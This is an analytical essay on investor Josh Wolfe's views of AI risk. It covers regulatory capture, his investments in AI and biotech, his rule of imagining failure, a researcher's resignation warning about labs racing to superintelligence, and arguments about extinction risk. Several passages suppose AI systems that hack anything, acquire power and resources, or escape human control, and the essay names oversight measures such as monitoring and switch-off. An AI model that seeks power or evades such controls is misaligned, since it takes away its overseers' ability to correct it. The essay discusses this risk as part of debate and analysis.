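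### Who benefits from fear of AI

Wolfe is not known to have argued, as many critics of AI regulation do, that the big companies encourage fear because it helps them. He came closest when he described OpenAI as a closed system growing in monopoly power, but that is a complaint about its market position rather than its sincerity. On the podcast, he examined only the accelerationists' motives.

Other investors did make the argument. Fortune (2023) reported that Bill Gurley, two months before the podcast, said leading AI companies were spreading a negative message about open-source models "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wrote in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, which it republished, that the "true purpose" of calls for regulation was to suppress open-source innovation and competition. In August 2026, according to Fortune (2026),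 the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks repeated his accusation that Amodei's strategy was "regulatory capture".

Regulatory capture is a real danger. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines it as industry using regulation for private benefit at the public's expense. A large company can afford an expensive license more easily than a start-up can. But a rule that applies only to the largest developers burdens the incumbents most. In a post reprinted by The Code, Anthropic says it tries to design its proposals that way. Anyone can check this by looking at which companies a proposed rule covers and what it would cost them.

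A company's motive for warning about AI doesn't settle whether the warning is true, but it is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't share that motive. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. He also notes that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere and did not originate as a sales pitch, but weaker evidence that it is correct, since sincere experts can be wrong. A sincere executive can also propose a rule that suits his company.

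The same standard applies to evidence that AI companies would welcome. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped pay for the trial with laboratory novices and had a representative on its advisory board. The result is still worth taking seriously because Hong and colleagues registered their main test in advance and the people scoring the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

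Strict rules on open models or on AI for biology could have cost Wolfe money. Lux Capital had stakes in open AI platforms and had backed Cajal Neuroscience, which works on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, two of the diseases he named when he described the harm precaution would do. According to the letter, he was a director of Cajal. A quarter later, Lux told its investors that the combination of biotechnology and AI was "an exceptional area for future investment returns". President Biden's executive order had already set a reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data that was a thousand times lower than the one for other models. Evolutionary Scale, which Lux had helped create, released a model in 2024 that exceeded the biological threshold about tenfold.

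Wolfe may still be right about the harm delay would cause, and he may have invested in these companies because he already believed in them. But his investments mean that his estimates of the danger and of the cures need support from people with less at stake, and he offered none on the podcast.

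## 2024 to 2026: Wolfe's later remarks and his rule of imagining failure

Wolfe has talked about AI often since the 2023 podcast, mostly as an investor deciding what to fund. He has made no known statement since then on whether AI could wipe out humanity, but some of his remarks bear on the question, as does a rule he likes to repeat: "failure comes from a failure to imagine failure."

### Robots, laboratories and rivals

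In a 2024 interview on the Odd Lots podcast, *Lux Capital's Josh Wolfe on Investing in Robotics*, Wolfe predicted that robots would soon astonish people as ChatGPT had. He found it "pretty eerie and pretty cool" that one robot can learn a task and pass the skill to others. He didn't say so, but a mistake could spread the same way.

Wolfe wants robots to go as long as possible between blunders, and he has his own, ruder name for what engineers call the mean time between failures. His example was an early robot vacuum cleaner that couldn't tell spilled chocolate milk from a dog's mess and smeared it across the floor. A robot that works for 1,000 hours and blunders four times averages 250 hours between blunders. Engineers fix what went wrong and try to raise that figure.

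He was most excited about automated science. He described a scientist on a beach in the Bahamas ordering an experiment from an iPad. Robots would do about 90% of the handling, and the software would then suggest the next experiment. He said Lux had funded some of these laboratories. In the 2025 trial with laboratory novices, few people completed all the tasks, which they had to do by hand. A robotic laboratory could remove that obstacle for an attacker as well as for a cancer researcher, unless its operators check what customers order. Wolfe did not mention this risk on Odd Lots.

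Wolfe discussed automated laboratories again in March 2025 on Shane Parrish's podcast, The Knowledge Project. Farnam Street's summary of the interview, *Josh Wolfe*, also includes the point that countries which restrict AI may fall behind competitors that don't. The wording is Farnam Street's, but the point matches what Wolfe had said about China and Russia in 2023. It gives a country a reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't count against limits that rivals accept together.

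By June 2025, Wolfe's example of a machine refusing its user had become political. In ChinaTalk's *Josh Wolfe on Elon and the Tech Right, R&D, and Parenting*, he complained about Chinese models that never discuss Tiananmen Square or the Uyghurs. He wanted poorer countries to use American models, open or closed, and to absorb "Popperian hypothesis, conjecture, and criticism" along with them. The phrase links his faith in criticism to Karl Popper.

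In the same interview he called effective altruism "rational" and noted its interest in "low-probability, high-magnitude events". The movement tries to work out where money does the most good, and has long been a major funder of research on AI catastrophe, which he did not mention. Asked what he would do with $10 billion for philanthropy, he chose cognitive behavioral therapy for everyone in the country. He evidently does not object in principle to spending money to guard against unlikely disasters, but he did not bring up AI as one.

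Wolfe also told ChinaTalk that he doesn't believe in free will. That is in tension with the contrast he drew in 2023 between people, who want to rule one another, and machines, whose incentives people program. If genes and upbringing give a person ambitions that nobody chose, training might also give a machine tendencies that nobody chose, though Wolfe did not draw that conclusion.

### The airplane and the parachute

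Wolfe was already using his rule about failure in June 2023, almost six months before the podcast. In Stanford eCorner's *Learn to Imagine Failure* (2023), he traced it to his childhood, when expecting the worst made it easier to bear. He said that Lux co-founder Peter Hébert looks at a start-up and asks how it might succeed, while he himself asks how it will go "terribly wrong" and what they can do to prevent that.

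He also said that most entrepreneurs are "risk killers" who identify a danger and try to get rid of it, rejecting the popular picture of them as lovers of risk. In his view, a founding team therefore needs both an optimist and a realist who can "put the brakes on". On the podcast that November, he scorned people who wanted to put the brakes on AI. The two remarks are compatible, since a cautious government slows every company and a cautious founder only their own, but he clearly doesn't think slowing down is foolish in itself.

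The rule is more about noticing possible disasters than estimating their odds. People don't prepare for a disaster they haven't thought of, so it helps to imagine many, including some that probably won't happen. The psychologist Gary Klein turned a similar idea into an exercise called the premortem, in which a team supposes that its project has already failed and each member writes down why. Daniel Kahneman, whom Wolfe considered a friend, recommended it as a remedy for overconfidence. Neither the exercise nor Wolfe's rule determines how much to spend on each danger.

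One example comes from his own investments. Late in 2024 he was hearing so much talk of an American golden age that it felt to him like "an echo chamber of optimism". He told his wife, who runs a hedge fund and manages the family's money, that they should buy put options, contracts that pay when prices fall. He wanted options that would pay only after a steep fall, because these are cheap. He told ChinaTalk that the options did very well when President Trump's tariffs hit the markets the following spring, though he gave no figures.

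An invented example shows why someone would buy such a contract without expecting a crash. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a put that pays for any fall below 80 costs 1. If the index drops to 65, the put pays 15. A buyer who thinks this has a 10% chance of happening, and that otherwise the put will pay nothing, expects to gain

0.10 × 15 − 1 = 0.5.

The buyer is right to pay the 1, even though they will lose it nine times out of ten. The rest of the money can stay in shares.

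In June 2026 Wolfe described two more possible disasters. Garfinkle (2026), in *Lux Capital cofounder Josh Wolfe’s limited-odds, high-stakes 2027 predictions*, reports that one was a fall of perhaps 10% to 15% in the Nasdaq, concentrated in the largest technology companies. Wolfe called it a "lower probability, high magnitude outcome", much as he had described an engineered virus in 2023. In the other, the war in Iran would lead to a fertilizer shortage and then a food crisis on the edge of Europe, perhaps in Macedonia or Bulgaria. Migration would make the crisis worse, the EU's economy and currency would suffer, markets would panic, and far-right strongmen would rise. He put the odds of this at about 10%.

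Wolfe had described this scenario to people in intelligence work, hoping they would refute it. They told him instead that Europe's next strongman was already alive and waiting for his chance, which he found "chilling". Their answer concerned only the end of the scenario and was no evidence that a fertilizer shortage would set it off. For a sequence of five events to have a 10% chance, each must be about 63% likely on average, given that the earlier ones have happened. Wolfe took his European scenario seriously even though it is open to an objection that critics of AI doom often raise, that too many things would have to go wrong one after another.

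Lux also runs exercises called Riskgaming, in which players imagine trouble by taking roles in a crisis. At least one, *DeepFaked and DeepSixed*, deals with AI and election security. The danger in that game is people using AI to deceive other people, which is the kind of danger Wolfe's cynicism would lead him to look for.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The fear of AI doom reached a much larger audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). He expected systems that could hack anything and "acquire real power and resources".

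Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he no longer stood to gain from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Another article in Fortune (2026) suggests that the audience was already hostile to the industry for other reasons. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. The view count is therefore a poor measure of how many people had come to fear extinction.

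The post also drew attention to the odds that AI researchers were discussing among themselves. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put typical estimates of the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or 20%, and sometimes far higher. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Such figures are personal judgments, like Wolfe's 10% for Europe, and "catastrophe" can include disasters that most people would survive.

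The Next Web called the companies' position a trap. The companies' staff believe the danger is real, but they also believe that a company that stops alone will give the lead to its least worried competitor. Wolfe's point about rival countries has the same form. It explains why nobody stops, but it has no bearing on how large the danger is.

Wolfe has no known post on X about Coxon, or about doomers, extinction or AI safety in any year.

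### Applying the rule to AI

Wolfe has not said how his rule applies to AI doom. A charitable interpretation is that he imagines disasters so that he can prepare for them and carry on. He bought put options and kept funding start-ups. He gave a European collapse a 10% chance without asking anybody to halt anything, and when Crichton raised engineered viruses in 2023, he talked about vaccines. He can also follow the rule without believing every story of disaster. He had thought about machines taking over and had decided that they lacked a motive.

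A less charitable interpretation is that he exempts AI from a rule he applies to everything else. He consulted intelligence professionals over a 10% chance of strongmen in Europe, while people who build AI give similar odds to something much worse. Wolfe could answer that he doesn't accept their figure, but he has given none of his own. Besides, the rule is meant for people who feel sure that something won't happen. On the podcast he imagined in some detail how a machine might refuse a request, but he hardly imagined a takeover. He asked others to refute his European scenario, but on AI he named a scientist who agreed with him and did not go through the reasoning of those who disagreed.

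The charge of inconsistency is stronger when the risk is extinction. Put options and error correction work only if someone survives, so the only useful preparation happens beforehand. Wolfe's account at Stanford allows for this, because he said he asks both how failure might happen and what he can do to prevent it. Trying to prevent extinction wouldn't commit him to a pause in AI development. Testing a model in isolation, monitoring it and making sure people can switch it off are all ways of killing a risk in his sense.

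The charitable interpretation holds up better for disasters that people survive. Investors can hedge against a market crash, and governments can stockpile masks before an epidemic. Some AI failures will also be survivable, and people can learn from them, as they did from the break-in at Hugging Face in 2026. Wolfe's best defense would be that small failures will come first and give enough warning. For that to be true, lessons from weaker systems must still apply to stronger ones, and people must act on them in time.

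### Progress that compounds

Although Wolfe imagines disasters, he remains optimistic about the long run. "Life will always continue to get better because of technology," he said in the interview Garfinkle reported. He was still cynical about people, but he thought that "technology compounds because of science" and that progress would continue despite the headlines.

The past two centuries are good evidence for most of this. Around 1800, more than four in ten children died before the age of five, compared with about one in twenty-five now. Two world wars and several severe epidemics interrupted the improvement but didn't end it, because the survivors still had the knowledge and could build on it.

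"Always" is harder to defend, because compounding makes up for setbacks only if something remains to compound. Something that improves by 2% a year becomes about seven times as good in a century. But if it loses 100% in any one year, it ends at zero, regardless of the other ninety-nine. Investors call this the risk of ruin, and it is why a sensible investor doesn't stake everything on a single bet, even a favorable one.

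Science also compounds the power to do harm, as with the fertilizer in Wolfe's European scenario. Early in the twentieth century, the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and roughly half the world's people now eat food grown with fertilizer that depends on it. The same process kept Germany supplied with explosives in the First World War, and Haber directed its first large attack with chlorine gas. If human nature stays as bad as Wolfe thinks while tools become more powerful, a jealous or vain person will be able to do more harm. His two beliefs together are a reason to worry about the misuse of AI, even if AI never develops goals of its own.

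### Old fears and new ones

Wolfe has a theory about which fears to ignore. He told ChinaTalk that when parents say "it will rot your brain", they have identified the next $10 billion industry. His examples were rock and roll, television, chat rooms, video games and rap. He was talking about entertainment rather than AI doom, and he made an exception for TikTok, which he objects to for other reasons. But the size of an industry shows only that people will pay for its product, even a harmful one such as cigarettes.

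A closer parallel to AI is the alarm over genetic engineering. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, because they feared creating a new disease. The next year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules. No epidemic followed, and governments later relaxed many of the rules. The fear was exaggerated, as Wolfe would expect. But the pause was short and did little harm to medicine. American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria in 1982.

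Other warnings were right, and people in authority dismissed them. Oil companies began selling gasoline with added lead in 1923. The following year, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had discovered the additive, responded by washing his hands in it in front of reporters. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good reason for a ban, and the United States did not finish removing lead from gasoline for road vehicles until 1996. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last common form of asbestos until 1999.

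Anyone can lengthen either list to suit an argument, so the lists don't show how often technological fears come true. They also don't account for fears that may look foolish because people acted on them. Engineers spent years repairing computers before 2000, and when little went wrong on New Year's Day, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

Lead and asbestos did great damage, but people lived to ban them. With extinction there is no such afterward, and this makes the record of past survival much less comforting than it seems. Suppose that AI had carried a 5% chance of ending humanity in each of the four years since ChatGPT came out. The chance of getting through all four would be

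0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81, or 81%.

Humanity's survival so far is therefore almost as likely if AI is very dangerous as if it poses no danger. Most people who fear AI doom also expect the risk to rise as the systems improve, so survival in the early years is even weaker evidence against their view. And whatever the odds were, anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, because otherwise nobody would be alive to look.

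This doesn't make AI dangerous. Someone could say the same about any invention that people have feared would end the world, so there has to be some way to dismiss the bad ideas. Physicists found one before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began work in 2008. Some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as violent throughout the universe for billions of years, and that the dense stars they struck were still there. They didn't rely on earlier accelerators having been harmless. There is no similar natural evidence about machines more capable than people, so the evidence has to come from examining how AI systems behave, including in tests like the ones that went wrong in July 2026.
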